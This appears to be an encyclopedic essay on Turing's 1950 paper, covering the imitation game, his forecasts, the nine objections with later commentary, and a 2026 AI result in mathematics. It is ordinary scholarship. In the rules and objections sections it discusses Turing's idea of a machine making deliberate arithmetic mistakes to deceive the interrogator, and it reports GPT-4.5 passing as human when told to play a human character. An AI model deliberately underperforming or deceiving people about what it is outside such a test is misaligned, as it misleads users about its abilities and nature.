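# Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950) and the imitation game

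## The imitation game and the forecast for 2000

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, published in the philosophical quarterly *Mind* in October 1950, Alan Turing considered whether machines can think. He thought the question too vague to answer as it stood, so he replaced it with what he called the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players and must say which is which. Later writers called the version in which one hidden player is a machine and the other a human the "Turing test". In the rest of the 28-page paper, Turing explained what a digital computer is, answered nine objections to the idea of a thinking machine, and proposed building a simple learning machine and teaching it as one teaches a child.

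Turing (1912–1954) was an English mathematician. In 1936 he described a universal computing machine on paper, and during the Second World War he worked on breaking the German Enigma cipher. By 1950 he was at the University of Manchester, which had one of the first working electronic computers.

### From chess to conversation

The imitation game began as a chess experiment, which Turing described at the end of "Intelligent Machinery", a report he wrote in 1948 for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. The experiment needs three men and no computer. One man, B, works a "paper machine", which means he follows by hand a written set of rules for choosing chess moves. The other two, A and C, are "rather poor" players. C sits in a separate room and plays by messages against either A, who thinks for himself, or B, who follows the rules. Turing expected that C "may find it quite difficult to tell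 which he is playing", and added that he had done a rougher version of the experiment.

To explain the choice of poor players, Temtsin and Bartneck (2026), in *Turing's First Imitation Game*, point to research showing that weak chess players depend more on searching through possible moves, while strong players depend more on recognising familiar positions. A poor player's thinking is therefore closer to what the paper machine does. A simpler reason may be that the rules produced chess that was only "not very bad", which would have stood out at once next to a strong player's.

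In his 1948 report, Turing called learning languages the most impressive field for a machine because it was the most human, but he set it aside because it seemed to require sense organs and the ability to move about. The 1950 test relied entirely on conversation. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, attributes this change to two critics Turing met in 1949. Geoffrey Jefferson, a Manchester neurosurgeon, said in a public lecture that June that he would not equate machine with brain until a machine could write a sonnet from real feeling. He also followed Descartes in treating speech as the mark of the human mind. A parrot, he argued, repeats what people have taught it and never uses words to express its own thoughts. Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher at the same university, helped organise two discussions on "Mind and Machine" there in October and December.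 He considered chess weak evidence of machine intelligence because anyone can write down its rules, so a machine can play it automatically.

Turing's copy of Jefferson's lecture survives with his pencil mark beside the passage on Descartes, so he certainly read the argument, probably around Christmas 1949. Gonçalves infers, reasonably, that Turing gave up chess as a concession to the two men. In the paper, Turing's stated reason is that question and answer lets the interrogator bring in "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". The interrogator may still ask about chess.

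### The rules

Turing first describes the game with three people and no machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit out of sight of an interrogator (C), who may be of either sex and knows them only as X and Y. C questions both and must then say which is the man and which is the woman. A tries to make C answer wrongly. If C asks about the length of his hair, for example, he may reply that it is shingled, with the longest strands about nine inches long. B tries to help C, and Turing thought that truthful answers were probably her best strategy. She can say that she is the woman and that C should ignore the other player, but this doesn't help, because the man can say the same. The players write their answers so that C can't identify them by voice. Ideally, they use a teleprinter, a typewriter that sends text by wire to another room.

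Turing then replaced the man, player A, with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would make mistakes as often as when the players are a man and a woman. He proposed this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?"

Turing liked the new question because it separates a person's intellectual abilities from their physical ones. He did not want to penalise a machine for failing in a beauty competition, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The hidden players, whom he also called witnesses, may brag about their charms or their strength as much as they please, but the interrogator cannot ask for a demonstration.

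Turing gave a few sample questions. When asked to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the witness declines, saying he never could write poetry. When asked to add 34957 to 70764, he waits about 30 seconds and answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Turing didn't comment on the error. Later in the paper he wrote that a machine built for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, so he may well have put this one in for attentive readers to notice. It could also be a misprint. Jack Copeland (2004) notes in his introduction to the paper in *The Essential Turing* that the typescript is lost, so nobody can check. The last question is a chess ending with a king and rook against a bare king, and the witness correctly gives the mating move after 15 seconds.

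Turing recognised that the game might be unfair to the machine. A man pretending to be a machine would fail at the first long sum, and a machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but be too unlike a man to pass. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play well. Success would therefore count in favour of thinking, but a machine that failed might still be able to think. Copeland concludes from this that Turing was offering a criterion for thinking rather than the definition that many textbooks attribute to him.

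### Why only digital computers may play

Turing still had to define "machine". He wanted to allow every engineering technique, including experimental ones whose results the builders could not explain, but exclude human beings born in the usual manner. He could not find a definition that did both. He considered requiring the engineers to be all of one sex, but noted that someone might one day grow a complete person from a single skin cell, which would be a triumph of biology but would not count as building a thinking machine. He therefore admitted only digital computers, and spent the next two sections of the paper arguing that this restriction excludes much less than it seems to.

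In 1950 a "computer" could still be a person who calculated for a living, following fixed rules from a book and working on paper. Turing explained the machine by comparison with this person. It has three parts:

- The store holds information. It corresponds to the clerk's paper, to the rule book, and to whatever he keeps in his head.
- The executive unit carries out the single operations, such as multiplying two numbers.
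- The control makes sure that the machine obeys its instructions correctly and in the right order.

The store holds instructions as numbers, like everything else. In Turing's example, 6809430217 is the instruction to add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result back in 4302. The final 17 is the code for that operation. Other instructions send the control to a different place in the list, or do so only if some position contains 0. These matter most because they let the machine repeat a short list of instructions until some condition holds. Turing compared this to a mother who wants her son to ask at the cobbler's every morning whether her shoes are ready. She can tell him afresh each day, or she can pin up one notice in the hall, with an added instruction to destroy it once he has brought the shoes home.

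A computer of this kind belongs to a larger class, the discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another with nothing in between that matters. Turing's example is a wheel that clicks round by a third of a turn every second unless somebody holds it with a lever. A lamp lights in one of its three positions. If q1, q2 and q3 are the positions, this table describes the whole machine:

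| | Wheel now at q1 | Wheel now at q2 | Wheel now at q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next position, lever off | q2 | q3 | q1 |
| Next position, lever on | q1 | q2 | q3 |
| Lamp | off | off | on |

Anyone who has the table, the starting position and the movements of the lever can work out everything the wheel will do. Turing wrote that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might determine whether an avalanche kills a man a year later, but small errors do not grow in this way in a discrete-state machine.

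Digital computers have far more states than the wheel. Turing measured a machine's size by its storage capacity, the base-two logarithm of its number of states. The wheel has three states, so its capacity is about 1.6 bits. The Manchester computer had about 2<sup>165,000</sup> states, so its capacity was about 165,000 bits. For comparison, he imagined a clerk with 100 sheets of paper, each with 50 lines and room for 30 digits on a line. The clerk can fill them in 10<sup>150,000</sup> ways, roughly the number of states of three Manchester machines combined.

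Predicting a discrete-state machine's behaviour from its table is a calculation, so a digital computer can do it. A digital computer with enough storage and speed can therefore mimic any discrete-state machine, provided that someone writes a new programme for each one. Turing called this property universality. If the mimicked machine played the imitation game as B and the computer played as A, no interrogator could tell them apart. So if some discrete-state machine can do well in the game, a digital computer can too.

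The argument from universality covers only discrete-state machines, and Turing conceded that strictly speaking there are none, because everything really moves continuously. One of the nine objections he considers is that a discrete-state machine cannot mimic the nervous system, because the nervous system is continuous. The argument also doesn't establish how much storage a machine would need to play the game well.

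At the end of section 5, Turing restated his question in its final form: could one particular digital computer, given adequate storage, more speed and an appropriate programme, be made to play the part of A satisfactorily, with a man taking the part of B? He was asking about computers that one can imagine, not whether the few then in existence would do well.

### A woman or a human being?

Player B is a woman in section 1 and a man in section 5. Turing did not explain the change, and scholars still disagree about what the machine is supposed to imitate.

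On one reading of the imitation game, the machine must pass as a woman. A's task in the original game is to pass as a woman, the machine takes A's place, and Turing never announced a new task. Amy Kind, in *Computing Machinery and Sexual Difference*, collects the arguments for this view. Saul Traiger argued that substituting one player for another presupposes that the game stays the same. Turing asks about the interrogator's errors when the game "is played like this", and Judith Genova (1994) saw no reason why "this" should introduce a new question for the interrogator, who could still be trying to tell the sexes apart. Genova also connected the game with Turing's life as a homosexual man, arguing that by mixing up men, women and machines he showed that people can cross any such boundary. Warren Sack (1996), in *Replaying Turing's Imitation Game*, agreed that AI researchers had removed the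 woman from their accounts of the game, but he was wary of letting Turing's biography determine the meaning of the essay.

The other reading, on which the interrogator has to tell a human from a machine, has more textual support. In section 5, a man plays B. In section 2, Turing says the machine's best strategy is to give the answers "that would naturally be given by a man", which Kind finds hard to square with the gender reading. That would be strange advice for a player who has to pass as a woman. In discussing mistakes in section 6, Turing imagines an interrogator setting sums to unmask the machine, and such an interrogator must know that one of the players is a machine. Copeland adds two later statements. In 1951 Turing spoke of a computer imitating a brain, and in a 1952 radio discussion he said that the machine "has to try and pretend to be a man". Colin Allen suggested that by "man"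 Turing may have meant a human being of either sex, which Sterrett finds very plausible.

This is decent evidence that Turing mostly had the human-or-machine game in mind, though it leaves the man-woman game with no obvious purpose. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges dismissed the man-woman game as a "red herring". Copeland has a better answer, which is that it provides a baseline. One first measures how often interrogators go wrong with a man and a woman, then checks whether they go wrong as often with a computer and a human.

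In *Turing's two tests for intelligence* (2000), Susan Sterrett argued that Turing's text contains two tests, which he wrongly took to be equivalent. She is interested in what the tests measure, and she repeats in *The Genius of the 'Original Imitation Game' Test* that she makes no claim about which one he intended. Readers nevertheless often count her among those who say he meant the gender test.

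In the test built on section 1, men and machines take turns as A, each playing against a woman, and the experimenter compares how often each is taken for the woman. The man has to notice which of his habitual answers would give him away, suppress them and invent better ones, and Sterrett regards this as the part that takes intelligence. Another deeply ingrained identity would work as well as gender. A machine can outscore the men, for example by passing in 3 per cent of its games when they pass in 1 per cent, and a shrewd interrogator makes the game harder for both. In the human-or-machine test, by contrast, the human player only has to be himself, and the result depends heavily on how good the interrogator is at spotting machines.

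Sterrett also thinks that a machine cannot do better than the human in this second kind of test. That is too strong, because interrogators could pick the machine as the human more than half the time. Her point about the interrogator's skill is much harder to dispute, since a credulous panel will make any machine look better than it is.

Gonçalves tries to dissolve the dispute. He counts four pairings in the paper (man and woman, machine and woman, machine and machine, machine and man) and thinks Turing varied them deliberately, as a physicist changes the conditions of a thought experiment to see what stays the same. He also suggests why Turing brought sex into the game. In his 1949 lecture, Jefferson had imagined a real tortoise in the company of a mechanical one, of the kind that the physiologist Grey Walter proposed. The real tortoise would find the mechanical one "a puzzling companion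 and a disappointing mate", because Jefferson believed that sex hormones produce behaviour that no automaton could copy. On this account, player B corresponds to the real tortoise, placed beside the impostor to expose it. The parallel is close, though Turing never mentions the tortoise in the paper.

Both versions are still in use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes a game with a person and a machine and omits the woman, while *Who are you?* (2026) replaces the male impersonator with the machine.

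### Two forecasts and a criterion

Turing gave his own forecast at the start of section 6, before turning to the objections. He believed that in about fifty years people would be able to programme computers with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> to play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. A capacity of 10<sup>9</sup> bits is 125 megabytes, about 6,000 times that of the Manchester machine.

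Turing's other forecast was about language. He thought the original question, "Can machines think?", was "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Yet he believed that by the end of the century the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". This is slightly at odds with the opening of the paper, where he called it absurd to settle the question by a Gallup poll. Gonçalves takes the two forecasts to be the same belief in different words. But one could come true without the other, since a machine might fool three interrogators in ten while educated people still refused to say that it thinks.

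According to Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, Turing chose an "average" interrogator because he would have expected experts on computers to explain the machine's performance away. Turing had observed in 1948 that people feel little temptation to see intelligence in something whose behaviour they can explain and predict.

Turing's 70 per cent was a prediction of how far programmers would have got by a certain date, not a pass mark. An interrogator who is right 70 per cent of the time still does noticeably better than the 50 per cent he would get by tossing a coin, and the machine still loses most of its games. (Interrogators have since done far worse. As *Who are you?* recounts, they took the language model GPT-4.5, instructed to play a human character, for the human in 73 per cent of games.) The criterion in section 1 has no percentage or time limit. It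 is whether the interrogator errs as often with the machine as he does in the man-woman game, so applying it requires playing the man-woman game to find that error rate.

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, ran the game with a man and a woman 37 times, using volunteers from a New Zealand university and setting no time limit. The interrogators identified the players correctly in 16 games (43 per cent) and wrongly in the other 57 per cent. A machine that misled interrogators in 30 per cent of its games would therefore fulfil Turing's forecast but fall well short of his criterion, which requires interrogators to be wrong as often as they are with a man and a woman. With so few games, the true rate of correct answers could be anywhere from 28 to 59 per cent, but even at the upper end a machine would have to mislead the interrogator about four times in ten. Turing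 seems to have distinguished the forecast from the criterion. As Temtsin and colleagues note, he said in the 1952 radio discussion that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine passed his test.

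## Nine objections to thinking machines and Turing's answers

Turing gave nearly half of his paper to nine objections. He admitted afterwards that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his own view, so his case depended largely on how well he could answer the arguments against it. Gonçalves points out that Turing answered them through the imitation game, often by asking whether the supposed difference between people and machines would show up in the interrogator's questioning. This is a good answer only to someone who accepts the game as a test.

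### Souls and fears

According to the theological objection, thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God has given to human beings but not to animals or machines. Turing rejected all of this, but replied in theological terms that the objection limits God's power. God could surely give a soul to an elephant, presumably along with a better brain, and could do the same for a machine. The machine's builders, like parents, would be providing a home for a soul that God creates. The reply succeeds, since even someone who believes in souls needs a further reason to think that God would refuse one to a computer.

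The next objection, which Turing called "heads in the sand," is that thinking machines would be so dreadful that we had better believe they are impossible. He thought people who held this view needed consolation more than refutation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds, correctly, that such fears might be a reason not to build thinking machines, but they are not evidence that building them is impossible.

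### The mathematical objection

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent logical system strong enough for arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Turing preferred his own related result because it concerns machines directly. Any digital computer that answers yes-or-no questions, even with unlimited storage and time, will answer at least one question wrongly or not at all. A person can apparently see the right answer, so, according to the objection, the human mind can do something that no machine can.

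Turing's example is the question whether some described machine will ever answer "Yes" to anything. He left out the proof, but the idea is simple. Let M be the machine under interrogation, and build a second machine, D, which contains a copy of M. Whatever anyone asks D, it ignores the question and asks its copy of M, "Will D ever answer 'Yes'?" It then gives the opposite of M's reply. If M replies "Yes", D only ever answers "No", so M was wrong. If M replies "No", D answers "Yes", and M was wrong again. M can avoid a mistake only by never replying. (D must be able to give M a full description of D, but programmers know how to write a program that reproduces its own text.)

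Turing replied first that the objectors had only asserted, without proof, that the human intellect is free of such limits. He didn't want to dismiss the argument that lightly, because people genuinely feel superior when a machine gets its critical question wrong. But he added that a person who catches this mistake has beaten only one machine. Another machine may answer the question correctly, and nobody can beat all machines at once. People also give wrong answers too often themselves to be very pleased about a machine's mistake.

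The mathematician Max Newman had made a similar point in Manchester on 27 October 1949, according to *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, notes from one of the discussions with Polanyi and Jefferson. Newman said that the unprovable statements come from a definite rule, so a machine can produce them too.

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose (1989) later developed the objection into an argument that the mind is not a machine. Suppose someone claims that a particular formal system, F, captures everything a human mathematician can prove. Gödel's method yields a statement that F cannot prove if F is consistent. Lucas and Penrose argue that the mathematician can see that this statement is true, so F doesn't capture all of her reasoning. The same argument applies to any other proposed system. It avoids Turing's second reply because the mathematician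 only has to outdo the particular machine that is supposed to match her, rather than every machine at once.

The main answer is that she cannot show her own reasoning to be consistent. Gödel proved only that the statement is true *if* F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional as well as she can. To assert the statement itself, she has to know that F is consistent. If F captures her reasoning, she would have to know that her own reasoning never leads to a contradiction, but by another of Gödel's theorems a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The same problem arises with M and D, because an onlooker can say that D will never answer "Yes" only if he already knows that M will stay silent rather than make a mistake.

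Penrose thought that mathematicians can simply see that their basic methods are sound. But Gottlob Frege thought the same about his axioms for arithmetic until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. So Turing's short reply still holds, and Lucas and Penrose have not supplied the missing proof.

The objection would also make little difference in the imitation game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the interrogator lacks the detailed knowledge of the machine's programming needed to write a question that the machine cannot answer correctly.

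### Consciousness

Turing found the argument from consciousness in Jefferson's 1949 lecture, which the *British Medical Journal* printed as *The mind of mechanical man*. To meet Jefferson's standard, a machine had to write a sonnet from real feeling and know that it had written it. Jefferson said no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or "grief when its valves fuse". It could at most signal such feelings artificially, which he called "an easy contrivance".

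Turing replied that, in its extreme form, this objection means that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same reasoning, the only way to be sure another person thinks is to be that person. This is solipsism, the view that one can be certain only of one's own mind. In practice, people keep to "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing was sure that Jefferson did not want to be a solipsist and thought he would probably accept the imitation game as a test instead.

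He then imagined an oral examination on a sonnet. He noted that examiners already use this two-party form of his game to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it parrot-fashion. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the witness answers that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner brings up Christmas and Mr Pickwick, the witness replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine an "easy contrivance" if it could keep this up. He thought Jefferson meant the phrase for something like a recording of a person reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on.

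The examination is a strong reply to the charge of parroting, because the witness must answer questions nobody prepared it for. Turing's charge of solipsism is weaker. Jefferson could say he believes other people have feelings because they have brains and bodies like his own, and that a machine's conversation, however good, doesn't give him that reason. He could hold this without doubting other people's minds. Turing conceded that consciousness is mysterious and that any attempt to say where it is located involves something of a paradox, but he denied that anyone has to solve the mystery before answering his question about the game.

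In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle gave a version of the objection that does not depend on solipsism. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules, and hands back other characters, which the people outside take for the answers of a native speaker. He still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that the man lacks, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

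The usual reply is that the man is only one part of what produces the answers. If anything in the room understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rule book and notes. The man's ignorance does not settle whether the system understands, just as a single nerve cell's ignorance does not show that a brain understands nothing. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rule book and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and would still not understand a word. Defenders of the reply answer that he would be running a second set of abilities that he has no access to. The two sides disagree about whether the man's own report settles what is understood, so it is hard to see how either could convince the other. The example does show that a good score in the game cannot answer the objection, since Searle assumes a perfect score from the start.

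### Things a machine will supposedly never do

Other critics grant that machines can do a great deal but name something that no machine will ever do. Turing's examples include being kind, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, falling in love, and enjoying strawberries and cream. He thought people based these claims on the machines they had seen, which were ugly and useful for only one narrow purpose. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He attributed many of the machines' limits to small storage capacity, and said that criticising a machine for too little variety in its behaviour is just a way of saying that it has too little storage.

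Turing took more seriously the claim that machines cannot make mistakes. An interrogator could set sums and identify the machine because it always got them right, so he wanted the machine to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes chosen to confuse the interrogator.

Turing also thought that the claim that machines never make mistakes confuses two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning is a fault in the mechanism, such as a failed valve, that makes the machine do something its designers did not intend. Philosophers usually discuss ideal machines, which by definition have no such faults, so in that sense machines never make mistakes. An error of conclusion is a false statement in the output. A machine in perfect working order can make this kind of error, for example by typing "0 = 1" over and over, or by drawing a reasonable general conclusion from misleading examples. Language models produce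 many false statements while running exactly as built, and these are errors of conclusion.

Gonçalves argues that Turing's test excludes machines engineered specifically to pass it, and that Turing wanted human-like fallibility to come from learning rather than trickery. Near the end of the paper, Turing did write that a taught machine would probably be fallible without special coaching, and he asked readers to reconcile this with his earlier remarks. But those remarks describe a machine programmed to mislead the interrogator about its arithmetic, so he can hardly have thought such tricks were against the rules.

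Turing answered the claim that a machine cannot think about itself by saying that a machine can work on its own programs and change them after observing the results of its own behaviour. He expected this in the near future. He also noticed that describing such a method seldom impresses critics, who find anything mechanical "rather base". He thought these critics were really making the argument from consciousness.

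### Lady Lovelace and the unit distance conjecture

Ada Lovelace wrote in her memoir on the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". The physicist Douglas Hartree, whom Turing quotes, commented that this does not rule out building a machine that thinks for itself or learns. It only means that the machines of her time did not seem able to do so. Turing agreed and added that the Analytical Engine was universal, so with enough storage and speed it could have mimicked a learning machine, if one is possible at all. His fuller answer, which is about learning, comes at the end of the paper.

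Another version of Lady Lovelace's objection is that a machine can "never do anything really new". Turing asked who can be certain that his own original work did not simply grow from a seed planted by teaching, or follow from well-known general principles. A further version is that machines never surprise us. Turing replied that they often surprised him, mostly because he had worked out in a hurry what they would do and got it wrong.

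Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues (2001), whose criticism the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, found this answer "mysterious" at best, because a machine that surprises its careless programmer has not originated anything. They have a point about the anecdote, since a die can surprise people too. But Turing had a better argument. He said that philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that a mind given a fact sees all its consequences at once. If this were true, working out consequences would be worthless. It is false, and much mathematical discovery consists of finding consequences that nobody had noticed.

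At the 1949 discussion, Newman proposed treating the matter as an experiment. According to the notes, he thought logic could not settle the question of mind and machine, which came down to a belief that machines cannot do anything "radically new". He wondered whether a machine could have produced Gödel's original paper.

A good test came in May 2026. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row at unit spacing give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives twelve. For large *n*, a carefully scaled grid does better, but its number of pairs still grows only slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, and most experts believed him. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models, which was general-purpose and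 not trained specifically for mathematics, had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's arrangements have at least *n*<sup>1+δ</sup> pairs, for some fixed δ above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* puts this at about one per cent more pairs each time the number of points doubles.

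Nine mathematicians checked, simplified and commented on the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Erdős's grid consists of numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Sawin explains that the natural way to improve on it, taking larger and larger pieces of one richer number system, only gives Erdős's result again. The model instead kept the size of the piece fixed and used a sequence of ever richer number systems. It then projected the resulting high-dimensional patterns onto the plane.

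Nobody knew how to order the model to do this, so Lovelace's sentence, taken literally, is not true of it. Whether the proof is "really new" depends on the standard. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, credited the model with "original ingenious ideas". Thomas Bloom gave a "moderated yes" to the question of whether it had taught mathematicians something about the problem, but noted that it brought no powerful new geometric tools. Timothy Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation, but he was relieved that it disproved the conjecture, because he thought a proof would have needed a major new idea.

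The argument against the result's novelty is that its parts already existed. Melanie Matchett Wood complained that the model's paper does not credit closely related earlier work, and thought the same group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had looked. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". But Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited complexity. He had thought of letting the complexity grow, and found the prospect "very scary". He warned that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

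The result is new by the standard mathematicians apply to each other. A person who refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by combining known tools in a way nobody had tried would get the credit for it. Requiring wholly new tools would exclude most published mathematics, and Turing's remark about the seed planted by teaching applies to people as much as to the model. One case is enough to refute the objection, which was that a machine can *never* do anything new.

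Turing expected his critic to reply that when a machine surprises someone, the creative act takes place in that person and reflects no credit on the machine. The nine mathematicians mostly argued about how original the ideas were. A critic could still say that the model did not understand what it had found and that the discovery really happened when people read the proof. As Turing predicted, this is Jefferson's objection again, and it is not about novelty.

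### Nerves and rules

The nervous system is not a discrete-state machine, since a small error in the information about the size of one nerve impulse may make a large difference to the size of the next. Turing answered the objection from continuity with the example of the differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuously varying quantities. When asked for the value of π, it gives a slightly inexact answer. A digital computer cannot predict that answer exactly, but it can choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with probabilities of, say, 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06, and the interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. This is enough for the game, though it won't persuade anyone who thinks that only a continuous system can really think, a belief that still needs a reason to support it.

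The objection from informality starts from the fact that nobody can write down rules for every situation. A driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but the rule doesn't cover what to do if both come on together. Turing agreed that no complete set of rules exists. The argument, as he worded it, is that anyone who lived by a complete set of definite rules would be a mere machine, but nobody has such a set, so nobody is a machine.

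Turing was right that this argument is invalid, but he misnamed its fault an "undistributed middle". An example of that fallacy is "all cats are animals, all dogs are animals, so all cats are dogs". The argument as he words it instead denies the antecedent, which means it goes from "if P, then Q" and "not P" to "not Q". The same mistake would be to argue that if it is raining the street is wet, and it is not raining, so the street is dry, when somebody may have just washed it.

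Turing also saw that the argument could be repaired by replacing rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are instructions that a person can consciously follow, such as stopping at red lights. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature applied to the human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". Turing accepted that something is some sort of machine if and only if it is governed by complete laws of behaviour. So if people had no such laws, they would not be machines. This version is valid, but nothing supports its premise that people have no such laws. Only scientific observation can find them, and no amount of searching would justify concluding that they don't exist.

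Turing described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given one sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict the answer to a number not yet tried. The program followed completely definite laws, yet someone could watch it for a thousand years without discovering them. Turing had used the same idea against Polanyi in October 1949. According to the notes of that discussion, Polanyi said that a machine is fully specifiable while a mind is not, and Turing replied that nobody could find the program in even a fairly simple machine by studying it from outside. The example shows that failure to find laws of human behaviour is no evidence that there are none, but it gives no reason to think that there are any.

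### Telepathy

Turing thought the last objection, from extra-sensory perception, was "quite a strong one". He wrote that the statistical evidence for telepathy was "overwhelming", though he would have liked to discredit it. In his example, the interrogator holds playing cards and asks both witnesses for the suit. The man, a good telepath, gets 130 right out of 400, while the machine has to guess and gets 104.

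Guessing would give 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 8.7. The machine's score is unremarkable, but the man's is about 3.5 standard deviations above chance, which a guesser would reach less than once in a thousand attempts, so the interrogator identifies the machine. Turing wondered whether the interrogator's psychic powers might influence the machine's random number generator and improve its guesses, and finally suggested a "telepathy-proof room".

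The Stanford Encyclopedia considers whether Turing was joking, and suggests that he may have been impressed by J. B. Rhine, who had reported successful card-guessing experiments in the United States from 1934. Turing named no experiments, but apparently stronger evidence had also come from Britain, and it was not foolish to take extrasensory perception seriously in 1950. Samuel Soal, a mathematics lecturer in London, had publicly attacked Rhine's methods before reporting success himself. Between 1941 and 1943 he tested a man named Basil Shackleton, who seemed able to guess the card *after* the one being looked at. According to Scott's *S.G. Soal* (1988), witnesses attended the sessions, and Soal posted copies of the score sheets to the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad, who presented the results in the journal *Philosophy* in 1944.

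Soal had faked his results. One participant reported seeing him change 1s into 4s and 5s on a score sheet, but he kept her account out of print until 1960 by threatening to sue. In 1978 Betty Markwick found that his supposedly random lists of target cards repeated earlier sequences with extra digits inserted, and that nearly all of the inserted digits were correct guesses. Soal's other famous subject, Gloria Stewart, had scored 25 per cent over more than 33,000 guesses, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance. Psi Encyclopedia's *Samuel George Soal*, published by the Society for Psychical Research, reports that most of her surviving score sheets were altered copies with forged signatures.

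The Stanford Encyclopedia finds no current statistical support for telepathy, so the objection's premise is unsupported. Even if telepathy were real, that would be a reason to change the conditions of the game, as Turing proposed, and critics would still have to explain why a machine could not be telepathic too.

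## Machines taught like children, and who would control them, 1948 to 1951

After answering the objections, Turing asked how to write a program that plays the imitation game well. He did not expect hardware to be the main obstacle. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> bits. He leaned towards the lower figures, and said he would be surprised if the game needed more than 10<sup>9</sup> bits, "at any rate against a blind man". For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10<sup>9</sup>. Engineers could already build a store of 10<sup>7</sup> bits, and parts of the machines worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

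The difficulty was filling the store. Turing wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working every day for fifty years and discarding nothing would produce 60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 digits, or about 1.1 billion, so he wanted a quicker method.

### A notebook with blank pages

Turing reasoned that an adult mind depends on its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He therefore proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain resembles a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that programmers could write something like it fairly easily. As a first approximation, he assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

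Turing did not expect anyone to design a good child machine at the first attempt. An experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. Turing compared this with evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected the experimenter to be faster than evolution, because survival is a slow way of measuring an advantage. The experimenter is also not limited to random mutations, and after finding the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

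Turing wrote that the machine would have no legs, so its teacher could not send it out to fill the coal scuttle, and that other children would make fun of it at school. He did not think its lack of a body mattered much. He cited Helen Keller, who became deaf and blind in infancy but could be educated because she and her teacher found a way to communicate in both directions.

Turing had already tried something similar in his 1948 report. He suggested that the cortex of an infant is an "unorganised machine", which training gradually organises. The simplest of his unorganised machines is a network of units connected at random. Each unit receives a 0 or a 1 from two others, and sends out 0 if both signals are 1 and 1 otherwise. In a second design, a trainer can switch each connection on or off, which makes it an early relative of today's neural networks.

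Turing designed another machine to learn from pleasure and pain signals. It starts with an incomplete table of what to do in each situation. When the table doesn't cover a situation, the machine chooses an action at random and enters it provisionally. A pain signal cancels all the provisional entries, and a pleasure signal makes them permanent. Turing had no computer to run it on, so he worked through it on paper. He trained the machine to be universal, but admitted that his technique was rather disappointing because it didn't much resemble the way people teach children. In 1950 he reported that he had taught a child machine "a few things", but that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

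### Rewards, punishments and *Casabianca*

In Turing's 1950 version of the rule, the builder must make the machine so that events shortly before a punishment signal are unlikely to happen again, while a reward signal makes the events that led up to it more likely to happen again. He pointed out that this does not assume the machine has feelings.

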